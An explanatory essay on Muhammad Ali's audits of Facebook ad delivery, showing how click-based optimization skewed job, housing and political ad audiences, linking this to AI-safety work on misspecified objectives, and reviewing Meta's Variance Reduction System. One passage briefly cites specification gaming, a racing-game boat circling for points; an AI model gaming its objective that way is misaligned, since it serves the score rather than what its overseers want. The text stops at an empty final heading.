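# Muhammad Ali's Facebook ad audits as evidence of harm from optimization in deployed AI systems

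## What did Ali's audits find, and how?

Muhammad Ali is a computer scientist who studies how online advertising systems distribute ads among users. He completed his doctorate at Northeastern University in 2023 under Alan Mislove. He stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher, working on the safety and evaluation of large language models, and has since moved to Amazon. His doctoral research consists of three studies of Facebook, published in 2019, 2021 and 2023.

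Ali had co-authors on all three audits. Piotr Sapiezynski, also of Northeastern, was equal first author with Ali in 2019 and 2021 and a co-author in 2023, and Mislove worked on all three. Aleksandra Korolova, then at the University of Southern California, and Aaron Rieke of the nonprofit Upturn worked on the first two. Miranda Bogen, also of Upturn, worked on the 2019 study, and Angelica Goetzen and Elissa Redmiles worked on the 2023 study.

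The studies are algorithm audits, in which researchers vary a system's inputs and compare its outputs to look for systematic bias. Ali and his co-authors had only black-box access to Facebook. They could use the system and see its outputs, but could not see its code, models or internal data.

### Targeting and delivery

Two separate decisions determine who sees an ad on Facebook. Ad targeting is the advertiser's choice of which users may see the ad. An advertiser can ask for people of a certain age or in a certain town, or upload a list of names and phone numbers for Facebook to match to accounts. Ad delivery is the platform's choice of which users in that audience actually see the ad. Most budgets cover only a fraction of the people an advertiser has targeted, which leaves much of the choice to the platform.

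Whenever there is room for an ad in someone's feed, Facebook holds an auction to choose among the ads whose target audience includes that person. According to Facebook's documentation for advertisers, which *Measuring the Harms of Personalization through Advertising* (Ali, 2023) draws on, the company weighs each bid together with its own prediction of how likely the person is to respond and a measure of the ad's quality. An ad that Facebook rates as relevant can therefore beat one with a higher bid. The advertiser chooses the response it wants, such as clicks, sets a budget, and usually lets Facebook do the bidding.

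Until 2019 the public argument about discrimination in online ads was mostly about targeting, where advertisers choose which users are eligible to see an ad. In 2016 ProPublica reporters had bought housing ads that excluded users with particular "ethnic affinities". Several researchers suspected that ad delivery could have a similar effect even when the advertiser excluded no one, but nobody had separated the platform's part from the advertiser's on a live system.

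### Paired ads

For *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent over $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads. Their basic method was to run two or more ads at the same time, with the same target audience and budget, and change one thing, such as the picture. If the ads then reached audiences with different demographic make-ups, the team called the difference skew. An uneven audience alone did not count as skew, because one group might have used Facebook more that day, which would affect every ad in the set equally.

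Each thing held constant rules out another explanation. Because the targeting is identical, the advertiser's choice of audience cannot be the cause. Running the ads simultaneously rules out differences in when men and women are online. The budgets must be equal because the team found that budget alone changes who sees an ad. Together, these controls also rule out competition from other advertisers, who may well pay more to reach women than men. Every ad in the set faces that same competition, so it cannot explain why one ad reaches mostly women and another mostly men.

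For many of the gender tests, the team generated 20 lists of a million random North American phone numbers each. Facebook matched about 220,000 numbers per list to accounts. The team used separate lists to keep copies of the same ad from bidding against each other. They repeated some tests with all adult US users as the audience to check that the lists were not producing the result.

Facebook tells advertisers how many men and women an ad reached but not their race, so Ali and colleagues inferred race from location. They used North Carolina's public voter records, which include each voter's race, to build a target audience with white voters from one group of media markets (the regions used for measuring television audiences) and Black voters from another. Because Facebook reports delivery by media market, they could count a user reached in Raleigh as white and a user reached in Charlotte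 as Black. About 10% of the ads went to people outside the chosen markets, whose race the team could not infer, and that share was similar regardless of what the ad was for.

### Budgets, pictures and invisible pictures

The budget test followed up on work by the economist Anja Lambrecht and a co-author, who had advertised careers in science and technology and found that more men than women saw the ads, although women clicked more often. They guessed that women were more expensive to reach. Ali and colleagues ran one ad with daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50. The audience was more than 55% male at the lowest budgets and less than 45% male at the highest. The correlation between budget and the share of men was -0.88 when the ad targeted all US users and -0.73 when it targeted the phone-number lists. So a small advertiser can end up with a mostly male audience just because its budget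 is low, without any judgement by Facebook about what men like.

From then on, the team kept the budgets within each experiment equal and varied the content of the ads. An ad for bodybuilding reached an audience that was on average over 75% male, while one for cosmetics reached an audience that was over 90% female. When the team removed the picture, headline and text from both ads, leaving only the link, the bodybuilding ad's audience was 48% male and the cosmetics ad's was 40% male. Restoring the headline and text changed little, but restoring the picture brought back nearly the whole gap.

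Two observations count against the idea that the audiences skewed only because men clicked on barbells and Facebook responded to those clicks. The skew was there from the start of the run, before many users could have reacted. And when the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the gender balance of the audiences reversed within an hour, while the rates at which men and women clicked showed no significant change.

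To test whether human reactions drive the skew, the team took five pictures stereotypically of interest to men and five of interest to women, and made copies that were 98% transparent. The copies looked like blank white squares to users, but software could still read the image data. If human reactions drove the skew, the invisible pictures should all have reached the same mix of people, but they did not. When the ads targeted all US users, the audience was 58% men for the masculine pictures and 44% men for the feminine ones. With the phone-number lists, the gap was smaller, a little over 43% against 39%, but still statistically significant. The team detected no difference between the audiences of the invisible pictures and those of the visible originals.

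No user could have responded differently to one white square than to another. Ali and his colleagues reasonably inferred that Facebook was classifying images automatically and using the result to steer ads before anyone had reacted to them. They could not say how the classifier worked.

### Jobs and houses

Bodybuilding and cosmetics ads pose little risk of harm. The team next tested job ads, which US law regulates. They advertised eleven kinds of job, including janitor, lawyer and AI developer, and made five versions of each ad with different stock photographs: a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman, and no person. Every ad linked to real listings on a real job site. All of them ran for 24 hours and targeted the same audience, and the team set Facebook to maximize clicks.

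In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber job ads, 85% female for supermarket cashier ads, and 75% Black for taxi driver ads. Comparing eleven jobs in pairs gives 55 comparisons, and with that many, some will look different by chance. Ali and colleagues used a stricter significance threshold to account for this, and most of the differences remained significant.

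The gender figures for jobs are more reliable than the race figures. All the job ads went to a single list in which every white voter lived in one group of media markets and every Black voter lived in another. If people around Charlotte were more interested in taxi work than people around Raleigh, or if Facebook predicted they were, the method would record a difference between places as a difference between races. The researchers guarded against this problem in the housing test by running each ad twice, to two lists with the white and Black markets swapped, but they did not do so for the job ads.

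The housing ads offered homes to rent or to buy, at the cheap or the luxury end, and ran for 12 hours beside a plain ad that linked to Google. The estimated share of white users ranged from 27% for luxury rentals to 49% for cheap houses for sale. There was little skew by gender. The plain ad's audience had about the same proportion of Black users as the audience for luxury rentals, so these numbers are best compared with each other, not with an even split. Two housing ads with the same targeting and budget could therefore reach noticeably different racial mixes. The effect is smaller than the one for jobs, but less open to the objection about geography.

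The test with invisible pictures showed that Facebook's advance prediction can skew an ad's audience by itself. But the job ads ran for a day, long enough for real clicks to affect delivery too, so it is unknown how much of the skew in the lumber ads' audience came from prediction and how much from clicks.

### Skew and discrimination

Ali and his coauthors were careful about what they claimed. They wrote that their lumber ads reached mostly white men, but that other people's lumber ads might not. They could not say which features of an ad caused the skew in the job and housing tests. But they thought that finding so much skew in a small set of ads made it likely that real employers' and landlords' ads were skewed too. This is a reasonable inference, but they did not measure it.

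Ali and colleagues also distinguished skew from discrimination. They did not claim that skew is wrong in itself or should always be corrected. When they advertised lists of the year's best albums, the country music ad went to an audience that was 80% white and the hip-hop ad to one that was 13% white, and they allowed that the system might have been matching ads to relevant audiences as intended. Cosmetics ads that go almost entirely to women may reinforce a stereotype, but are unlikely to break a law. Federal law does, however, forbid discrimination in the marketing of employment and housing. They called the skew in those ads potentially discriminatory in a legal sense, but left lawyers and courts to decide whether it was unlawful.

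They also raise a concern that has less to do with the law: a woman who never gets the lumber ad on Facebook has no way of knowing that it exists, and the employer who wanted to reach her may not know that she missed it. With newspapers, someone who wants to see the ads aimed at another group can buy that group's paper.

When the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sued Facebook in March 2019 over discrimination in housing ads, the company replied that the department had "no evidence" that Facebook's delivery system played a part. In another case, it argued that advertisers alone decided where and when their ads appeared. The paper came out within days of the housing lawsuit and directly answers both claims. It also casts doubt on a remedy Facebook had just agreed to in settling several lawsuits, which was to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender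 or ZIP code. These restrictions don't change delivery, and if they push advertisers towards broader audiences, they give the platform more users to choose from. After publication, Facebook asked the authors to label their race figures as "estimated", and they did. The company agreed to change delivery itself only in 2022, in a settlement with the Department of Justice.

### Political ads

For the 2021 study, the team applied the paired design to political ads and spent about $13,700. Most of the ads were copied from the Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump campaigns, and a neutral set urged people to vote. The team used party registration instead of race from the North Carolina voter records. With identical targeting and budgets, about 69% of the users who saw the Sanders ad were Democrats, compared with 47% for the neutral ad and 39% for the Trump ad.

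The same test on campaign donors showed no significant difference, which is odd because donors should be the easiest partisans to identify. Ali guesses that Facebook may have known too little about these users.

As with the invisible pictures, this study used content that only Facebook's software could see. The researchers made three ads that looked the same, with an American flag and a call to register to vote, and linked them to pages on a server they controlled. When Facebook's software checked a page, the server sent back the code of Trump's website, Sanders's website, or a neutral voting site. Everyone else went straight to the same government page on voter registration. Users therefore had nothing partisan to react to, but the skew remained. Reaching the same number of people in an audience that Facebook considered unsympathetic cost up to 1.5 times as much.

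In the longest experiment, which ran for seven days, the team tried to get the ads to everyone in each audience. They told Facebook to maximize reach, the number of different people who see an ad, and capped delivery at one showing per person per week. The Trump ad reached 21,792 people in a conservative audience. The Sanders ad, run at the same time with the same budget, reached 17,964, about 18% fewer. In the liberal audience, the Sanders ad cost $21 per thousand people and the Trump ad over $40. The neutral ad reached roughly 23,000 people in each audience, so differences in how liberals and conservatives use Facebook do not explain the gap.

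In the seven-day test, the researchers asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible, and the ad's content still affected whom they reached and at what price. This answers an objection one could raise to the job ad results, that the researchers had asked for clicks and Facebook merely found the people likeliest to click. However, the skew was weaker in larger audiences, and the team again ran its own ads, from an account without a real campaign's history. No US law requires online platforms to deliver political ads evenly. Ali's concern is that political debate suffers if candidates must pay extra to reach people on the other side.

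### Scams and clickbait

The 2019 and 2021 studies used test ads, but for the 2023 study the researchers recorded the ads that real advertisers were showing to Facebook users. They recruited a panel of users, 132 of whom contributed enough data to analyse, and used a browser extension to collect the ads shown in each person's desktop browser for three months. This yielded 88,509 different ads. People sorted 32,587 of them by hand into categories such as clickbait, deceptive offers, products that Facebook's rules appear to prohibit, and sensitive subjects like gambling, weight loss and personal finance.

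Monthly surveys confirmed that the panel disliked these categories. Participants disliked about half of the clickbait and deceptive ads they rated, compared with 29% of neutral ones. Ali groups the disliked categories together as "problematic", which is a broad label. Financial ads are the largest group under it, and they include ordinary credit cards and savings accounts as well as dubious loans.

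Problematic ads made up 12% of what the average participant saw, but they were unevenly spread. Just 36 people received 80% of the showings of deceptive ads, while the same share of neutral ad showings went to 60 people. Participants born before 1980 saw a proportion of problematic ads 5.1 percentage points higher than younger participants did. The proportion was 6.4 points lower for women, mostly because they saw fewer financial ads.

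Advertisers caused some of this, because those running clickbait and deceptive offers targeted older people more often than sellers of neutral products did. To isolate Facebook's part, the team used Facebook's explanations to users of why they are seeing an ad, which reveal the advertiser's targeting. In about a fifth of cases, the advertiser had kept the default setting of all adults in the United States. Among these ads, the share that was problematic was still 7.7 percentage points higher for older participants, and the share that was deceptive was 2.8 points higher for Hispanic participants.

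Ali attributes these remaining differences to the platform's optimization. That is plausible given the two earlier studies, but the evidence here is weaker. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of age runs from 2 to 13 points. The researchers also could not hold the ad, the budget or the competition constant, as they had when they bought the ads themselves. They compared shares of each person's ads instead of raw counts, which helps account for some people using Facebook far more than others. But they never saw the advertisers' budgets, and the 2019 experiments had shown that budget can change an ad's audience even when its content stays the same.

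## Is skewed ad delivery a case of optimizing the wrong objective?

When Facebook showed the lumber ads mostly to men, its software was, as far as anyone outside the company can tell, picking the ads with the highest score, as its engineers intended. Writers on AI safety call it a specification problem when the objective people give a system differs from what its designers or society want. Whether the audits found such a problem depends on how the score works and whose wishes count.

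### How a small difference becomes exclusion

In the documentation that Ali quotes, Facebook calls its prediction of a person's response the estimated action rate, and it judges an ad's quality partly from how many people hide the ad. The usual way to combine these with the bid is:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The ad with the highest total wins the slot. The real process has complications that Facebook has not fully documented, such as spreading an advertiser's budget over the life of the ad, but this basic rule is enough to show how skew can arise.

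In an invented example, a job ad has a bid of 10 and a quality score of 0.02. Facebook predicts a 2% chance that a certain man will click on it and a 1% chance that a certain woman will. The ad is then worth 10 × 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.22 in the man's feed and 10 × 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.12 in the woman's. If the best rival ad is worth 0.15 in both feeds, the man sees the job ad and the woman does not, even though neither was likely to click and the two predictions are only one percentage point apart. The employer would have to bid more than 13 to reach her, but only more than 6.5 to reach him.

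In practice, the rival ads vary from one auction to the next, so the audience is usually skewed toward men rather than completely male. Suppose the best rival is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 0.24. The job ad then wins about 92% of its auctions for men like this one and 50% for women like this one. With equal numbers of each, its audience is 65% male.

The formula has no term for gender or for whether men and women both get a chance to hear about the job. Predicted clicks are a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that the system maximizes instead of what people want from it. Facebook can count clicks within seconds, but it is hard to count the suitable applicants who never learned of a vacancy.

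### Who connects the audits to specification?

Ali makes this connection only briefly in his writing. In the introduction to his thesis, he argues that optimizing for immediate engagement may not serve users' long-term well-being and, in some areas, may conflict with social values and the law. In 2019, he and his colleagues had already urged lawmakers and platforms to weigh the optimization of ads against "desired societal outcomes".

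Outside Ali's group, the clearest link between the audit and optimizing the wrong objective comes from Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, which they revised after the audit came out. They borrow a distinction from software engineering between requirements, which describe how the world should be once a machine is in use, and a specification, which describes what the machine itself must do. A program can fully meet its specification without meeting the requirements. For example, they imagine software that distributes police officers fairly among neighbourhoods. If encounters with the police are more dangerous for minorities, that distribution can still harm minorities more. They cite the 2019 audit as a case where optimization can satisfy a specification, even one meant to be fair, without producing fairness in the world. The citation takes up one sentence, and they don't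 discuss the ad experiments.

Few other writers on AI safety seem to have used the audits this way. Citations of the audits are more common in research on fairness. In *Beyond Distributive Justice*, for instance, Quaresmini, Schiaffonati and colleagues (2026) cite the 2019 study as evidence that restricting advertisers' targeting does not fully remove discriminatory effects.

Rudner and Toner (2021) make the general argument about specification in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, without citing Ali. They distinguish between the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the objective the designer writes down), and the revealed specification (what the system actually does). Their examples include social media feeds that maximize engagement and end up promoting extremist material to some users, and an experimental Amazon tool for rating job applicants. Engineers trained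 the tool on the résumés of people Amazon had already hired, and it learned to mark down résumés containing phrases like "women's chess club captain".

The Amazon tool closely parallels the job ads, since in both cases a company used past behaviour as a guide to who suits a job. In Rudner and Toner's terms, the auction formula is roughly the design specification for ad delivery, and the 90% male audience for lumber jobs is part of the revealed specification. The audits measured only the revealed specification. Facebook's documentation outlines the design specification, but the ideal specification has to come from another source.

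Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, also draws on social media, arguing that recommenders predict behaviour well but fail the goals those predictions are supposed to serve. They learn more from quick reactions than from considered judgement, their suggestions then shape the behaviour they learn from, and the effects grow across millions of people. The harms Lerman describes, such as polarization and worsening mental health, are much larger than a skewed ad audience, but they are harder to trace to an algorithm because many other things changed while recommenders spread. Ali's paired ads established a narrower effect with much better evidence of its cause. His tests with transparent pictures also showed that delivery can skew before any new clicks have come in, so the skew doesn't require a feedback loop during the ad's run.

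### When does an incomplete objective become costly?

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) treats the question mathematically, again without citing the audits. In its model, a person cares about a set of features of the world but gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so improving one feature eventually means giving up some of another. The machine keeps raising its score by taking resources from the features its objective omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process converges, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible value.

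They also work out when that is a disaster. Loosely, two things must be true. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall very low. Under those conditions, optimizing any fixed objective that leaves something out will eventually make the person worse off than at the start, and the loss has no limit if the omitted feature can fall far enough.

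They illustrate this with a recommender whose designer cares equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four values cannot add up to more than 100, so the best outcome is 5 for each, a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement quality, and no value can fall below zero, the recommender raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to zero, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, the designer gains at first and loses later.

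Ad delivery resembles this model in some ways. The auction formula omits balanced access to jobs, and a slot that goes to one ad is unavailable to others. But the result about unlimited losses does not carry over, because an audience cannot be less than 0% female. The model also describes what happens as optimization continues, while Ali's experiments lasted from hours to a week, and the researchers could not make Facebook optimize harder to see whether the skew grew. The theorem is a good reason to expect a system to neglect what its objective omits, but we cannot use it to work out how much of the skew in the lumber ads came from such neglect.

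### Whose objective was it?

Facebook sells advertising. If it got more clicks by showing lumber jobs to men, one could say that the system served its owner's purpose and that its objective was not misspecified. Research on fair ad delivery lends this view some support. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a trade-off between a platform's utility and fairness to its users. In simulations by Quaresmini and colleagues, a platform that maximized only its utility systematically showed too few ads to the disadvantaged group.

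Kulynych and colleagues distinguish a company that wants to benefit society but is mistaken about what would do so from a company that has no incentive to care. In the first case a better specification helps, and for a certain class of models they find that the loss to society grows roughly with the square of the mistake. In the second case the harm is an externality, a cost that falls on other people, and rewriting the objective would also require changing the company's incentives. The audits can't show which case fits Facebook, because they recorded what its system did and not what its managers wanted.

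Another danger is deciding what the objective should have been only after seeing the result. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that a harmful outcome does not by itself show that a system was misaligned. If every bad result counts as proof of misalignment, any failure can be explained that way and nobody can test the claim. Großmann therefore wants people to specify the target in advance.

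Job and housing ads pass this test better than the other ads Ali studied. US law forbade discrimination in marketing jobs and housing long before Facebook existed, so that standard wasn't invented to fit the findings. Cosmetics and political ads have no such standard. Even for job ads, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) point out in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* that it is unclear whether Title VII, the federal statute on employment discrimination, applies to ad platforms. They also ask who is responsible when an advertiser chooses an objective such as clicks and the platform's way of pursuing it produces the skew.

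Skewed ad delivery fits the description of a misspecified objective well from the employer's point of view. An employer who wants applicants of both sexes, and picks "clicks" from a menu because it is the closest available option, has unknowingly specified the wrong objective. It is doubtful that the description fits for Facebook. For society, it fits well where a law or settled norm already establishes how ads should be delivered, and less well elsewhere.

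### No gaming and no goals

In the best-known examples of specification problems, a system exploits a loophole in its objective. Rudner and Toner mention a boat in a racing game that earned points by circling a harbour and repeatedly catching fire, without ever finishing the race. Facebook's software, by contrast, predicted clicks and ranked ads, and the audits give no sign that it found a loophole or pursued a goal of its own.

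This rules out calling the case specification gaming. But Rudner and Toner treat gaming as only one way a specification can fail, and the Amazon tool's failure did not involve gaming either. They are more worried about subtle errors that appear only over long periods or at large scale. Skewed delivery fits that description because no single user or advertiser can see it, and measuring it took pairs of ads and thousands of impressions.

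The objection does show that the audits provide no evidence about deception, resistance to correction or the pursuit of power. Those concerns depend on a system having aims and some understanding of its situation, and a click predictor can work without either.

### What the market does by itself

Ali and colleagues attribute the mostly male audience of their low-budget ads to competition in the ad market, where advertisers with small budgets tend to lose the auctions for the users other advertisers value most.

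In the invented job ad example, the ad is worth 0.22 for both the man and the woman if each has a 2% chance of clicking. But if rival advertisers compete harder for women, and the best rival ad is worth 0.15 for him and 0.25 for her, the job ad again reaches only the man. The woman is excluded even though the predicted chance of clicking is the same for both. This is hard to blame on one badly chosen objective, because the result comes from many advertisers each pursuing their own. Großmann makes the general point that systems can do harm together even when each meets its own target.

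Facebook wrote the rules of the auction and could have written others, but objecting to those rules is a criticism of market design and has little to do with using clicks as a proxy for something better. The budget results are therefore weak support for the argument about proxy objectives. The tests that varied only the content of the ads are much stronger support, because every ad in a set faced the same competition.

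### Real differences between groups

Facebook's predictions may have been right. If more men than women want to work in lumber, or are qualified for it, a system that targets likely applicants will reach more men. Ali's tests with job ads could not rule this out, because they compared ads for very different jobs.

Whether qualifications explain the skew matters under US law, because Title VII lets employers show a preference based on what a job truly requires. Imana and colleagues therefore compared ads for jobs with similar requirements at employers whose workforces differ. One pair advertised for delivery drivers at Domino's, where most drivers are men, and at Instacart, a grocery service where most are women. The two ads ran at the same time to the same audience. If qualifications explained the skew, both ads should have reached a similar mix of men and women. On Facebook, Imana and colleagues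 found a statistically significant gender difference that qualifications could not explain. They found no such skew on LinkedIn using the same method. This suggests that delivering job ads by algorithm does not inevitably produce this kind of skew, although failing to detect a difference does not prove there is none.

The team later applied the idea to race and education. In the United States, Black students make up 25% of enrolment at for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) paired three for-profit colleges with three public universities that also offered online degrees and were not very selective. Their first ads were neutral, with the same headline and a logo or a picture of the campus. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $50 budget, to lists of 15,000 white and 15,000 Black voters.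 The team repeated every test with the regions swapped, a precaution missing from Ali's job ads.

In all six runs, the for-profit college's ad reached a larger share of Black users than the public university's did, and in five the difference was statistically significant. The gap between Strayer University and Colorado State was 7 percentage points in one run and 11 in another that used pictures from the schools' real advertising, which showed a Black face for Strayer and a white one for Colorado State. The team also tested three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. The audience for an ad from one of them, DeVry, was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State's. The difference was significant in two of these three pairs.

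These gaps are much smaller than the one between lumber workers and cashiers, but harder to explain away. Still, Imana and colleagues acknowledge that users may know one school's name better than another's, or have relatives who went there. Pairing similar opportunities also controls for qualifications much better than for interest, since women might prefer delivering groceries to delivering pizza.

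But past marketing affects interest. For-profit colleges have been accused of aiming their recruitment at racial minorities. If many Black users responded to those campaigns, Facebook might now predict that similar users will respond, and show them more of a college's ads even if that college has stopped targeting anyone by race. The researchers propose this explanation but could not confirm it because they could not see Facebook's predictions.

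*Preference-Informed Fairness* (Kim, Korolova and colleagues, 2019), motivated partly by the ad audits, gives a precise answer to how much people's interest should count when judging whether outcomes are fair. It starts from an older rule, individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purpose at hand get similar outcomes. The rule is D(π(i), π(j)) ≤ d(i, j), where π(i) is what person i gets (either a definite outcome or a probability for each possible outcome), D measures how far apart two outcomes are, and d measures how different the two people are. This rule can make everyone worse off. If three equally qualified students each want an interview with a different employer, the rule forbids giving each student their favourite, because their outcomes would then differ.

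Kim and colleagues relax the rule. Person i may get something different from person j if i likes it at least as much as some alternative, p, that would have satisfied the old rule, meaning that D(p, π(j)) ≤ d(i, j). All three students can then have their favourite interview. The new rule still protects a student who would have preferred the interview that an equally qualified classmate got.

By this standard, a skewed audience is acceptable if the women who miss the lumber ad are at least as happy with the ads they see instead. It is unfair to a woman who is as well suited to the job as the men who saw the ad and would have preferred an equal chance of seeing it. The audits can't show how many such women there were, because they counted people by group and didn't collect anyone's preferences. Facebook's own evidence about preferences is also indirect, because predicting that a woman is unlikely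 to click on an ad is different from her turning down the job, especially if she never learns that the job exists.

### More capable systems

Whether a better predictor would help depends on where the skew comes from. If Facebook underestimated women's interest in lumber jobs because of a stereotype in its data, more accurate predictions would reduce the skew. But if the 2% and 1% in the invented example are the true rates, a perfect predictor would still show the job to the man and not to the woman. A better predictor would then help only if someone also changed the objective. The audits did not measure how accurate the predictions were, so we can't tell from them which case is more common.

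The audits count against Rudner and Toner's suggestion that, while machine learning stays within narrow, well-defined tasks, people will often notice specification problems quickly and those they miss will do limited damage. Predicting clicks is a very narrow task, yet researchers suspected for years that ad delivery might discriminate before anyone separated the platform's role from the advertiser's. How much damage skewed delivery did is unknown, because nobody has counted the people who missed a job or a home as a result.

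## Did changing the system remove the skew?

In 2019, Ali and colleagues predicted that limits on targeting would not stop discrimination that arises in delivery, and suggested four ways for platforms to change delivery. A platform could switch off optimization for some ads and show them to a random sample of the target audience. It could move job, housing and credit ads from the feed to a separate listing service, like Craigslist, where users search for listings. It could let advertisers set their own demographic goals, within the law. Or it could keep optimizing but require the algorithm to meet a chosen standard of fairness.

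Ali and his colleagues left the details of a fix to others. They warned that turning off the predictions would not be enough if Facebook kept the auction, because a small budget can also skew an ad's audience. Meta, Facebook's parent company, first tried a simpler change and eventually put a fairness constraint on its algorithm under legal pressure.

### Removing the demographic inputs

Facebook had long offered a tool called Lookalike Audiences. An advertiser uploads a list of people, such as its customers, and Facebook builds a larger audience of people who resemble them. In 2019 the company introduced Special Ad Audiences, a version for housing, job and credit ads that did not use demographic inputs such as age and gender.

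Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, gave the Lookalike and Special Ad tools lists of voters that they had deliberately skewed by race, gender, age or politics. From a list of 10,000 Black voters, the Lookalike tool built an audience that included 61% of a much larger list of Black voters but only 16% of a similar list of white voters. The Special Ad audiences were nearly as skewed by race. The researchers could check only people in North Carolina, and most of each audience probably lived elsewhere, so they called the results suggestive.

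Alan Mislove, who worked on the study, gave the likely reason in an interview with Callahan (*Mislove's Research Reveals Persisting Bias in Facebook AD tools*). Where people live, where they went to college and which pages they like all correlate with race, gender and age, so an algorithm can reproduce a demographic pattern without demographic data. An employer with a mostly white staff could upload its staff list and get a mostly white audience for its ads without anyone intending it.

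Special Ad Audiences was a targeting tool that determined who was eligible to see an ad, so the study did not directly test the prediction about delivery. But when Meta launched its new delivery system, it acknowledged that people's interests and activity could affect which groups see an ad even under the limits on targeting (Meta, 2023).

### The settlement and the Variance Reduction System

The housing case that began in 2019 ended in June 2022, when the Justice Department sued Meta and filed a settlement at the same time. The department called the suit its first challenge to algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. Under the *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied any wrongdoing, paid the Act's maximum penalty of $115,054 and agreed to stop offering Special Ad Audiences for housing ads. Because the case settled, no court decided whether skewed delivery had broken the law.

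Meta also had to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which brings the demographics of the people who see an ad closer to those of the users eligible to see it. The agreement required the system to cover only sex and estimated race or ethnicity, but Meta's *Expanding Our Work on Ads Fairness* (2022) said it would also cover age. Meta turned on the VRS for US housing ads in January 2023 and voluntarily extended it to job and credit ads later that year.

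The system compares two numbers for each group:

eligible ratio = the group's share of all ad impressions that the target audience received in the past 30 days

delivery ratio = the group's share of this ad's impressions

It then adds up the gaps:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Variance here means the share of impressions that would have to move between groups for each group's share to match its eligible ratio, which is different from what statisticians call variance. Suppose men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, and 65% of a job ad's impressions go to men. The variance is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15, so 15% of the impressions would have to move from men to women. For race, the sum covers four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and everyone else. Meta takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes.

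When the variance is too high, the VRS multiplies the ad's bid by a number that can be above or below one, and leaves the prediction of clicks unchanged. In the earlier invented auction, the job ad beat its best rival in the man's feed but not in the woman's. Multiplying the bid for the woman by anything over 1.3 would show her the ad, and multiplying the bid for the man by anything under 0.65 would stop him from seeing it. Either change would make the two outcomes equal, but only the first would show the job ad to someone who otherwise wouldn't have seen it.

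The software that chooses the direction uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance measurement, to which Meta adds random noise for privacy. It does not receive the user's race or gender.

Meta and the Justice Department agreed on targets that rose in stages during 2023. By the end of that year, variance had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of housing ads by sex and 81.0% by estimated race, counting only ads with more than 1,000 impressions (Justice Department, 2023). Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta paid to review its figures, found that Meta had beaten the first targets. For estimated race, 77.2% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions were within the 10% limit, compared with a first-stage target of 72.2%.

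### What the metric omits

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that Meta could meet these targets without giving more people access to housing ads. Their simplest example is an ad that Facebook shows once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Each group receives 100 of the 200 impressions, so if the eligible ratios are 50% each, the delivery ratios match them and the variance is zero, even though 100 of the 101 people who saw the ad were men. If the formula counted people instead of impressions, and the target audience had equal numbers of men and women, the variance would be about 0.49.

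The targets also give every ad above the minimum size the same weight, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. To estimate how much this could matter, the team assumed that housing ads vary in size much as nearly 33,000 political ads from 2024 did. The target for race lets 19% of ads exceed the 10% limit. If those were the largest ads, they would account for 78.9% of all impressions. The settlement allowed this, but the researchers had no evidence that Meta exempted its largest ads.

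The targets also allow total impressions to fall, so Meta could comply by levelling down, or showing an ad less to the group that sees it most without showing it more to anyone else.

Another problem with the eligible ratio is that it depends on how the platform delivered ads in the past. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, argues that a fairness goal should not. Suppose a target audience has equal numbers of men and women, but the men saw twice as many ads last month. The eligible ratio is then two-thirds male, and an ad shown to men two-thirds of the time has zero variance. This baseline defines a fair audience by who uses Facebook most, instead of giving each eligible person an equal chance. There is a case for it, since people who spend more time on Facebook have more chances to see any ad.

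### Testing the VRS

To test the VRS in practice, Imana and colleagues adapted the method of paired ads. Facebook applies the system to any ad that the advertiser labels as housing, so they ran each ad with the label and without it. They advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product rather than real housing, because Facebook requires advertisers to label housing ads. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget, to a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters balanced by race and gender. They tested each of the six ads three times for race and three times for gender, making 36 paired experiments.

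The VRS reduced variance. In all 18 tests for race, racial variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them it fell below 5%. Gender variance was already under 5% in 15 of the 18 tests without the VRS, so there was less to correct.

But across all the pairs, mean reach was 9.82% lower for the labelled ads, and the cost per thousand people reached was 12.02% higher. The team looked more closely at the hair product ad, which Facebook tended to show to Black women when the VRS was off. In four of the six experiments with this ad, the audience became more balanced once the VRS was on, but both of the groups being compared saw the ad less.

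The researchers also ran the hair product ad with employment and credit labels. Black users received 60–65% of its impressions without a label, about 43–44% with the housing label, and 55–60% with the employment or credit label. That last figure is still more than 10 points from the team's estimate of the eligible ratio. Meta had promised to use the VRS for these ads but had no legally binding target for them and may have applied a looser one. This result comes from one ad and three audiences, and the ad did not offer a job. Still, it is the best available evidence on whether Meta corrected the kind of skew that sent Ali's lumber ads to men, and it suggests the correction was weak.

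### How strong is the evidence?

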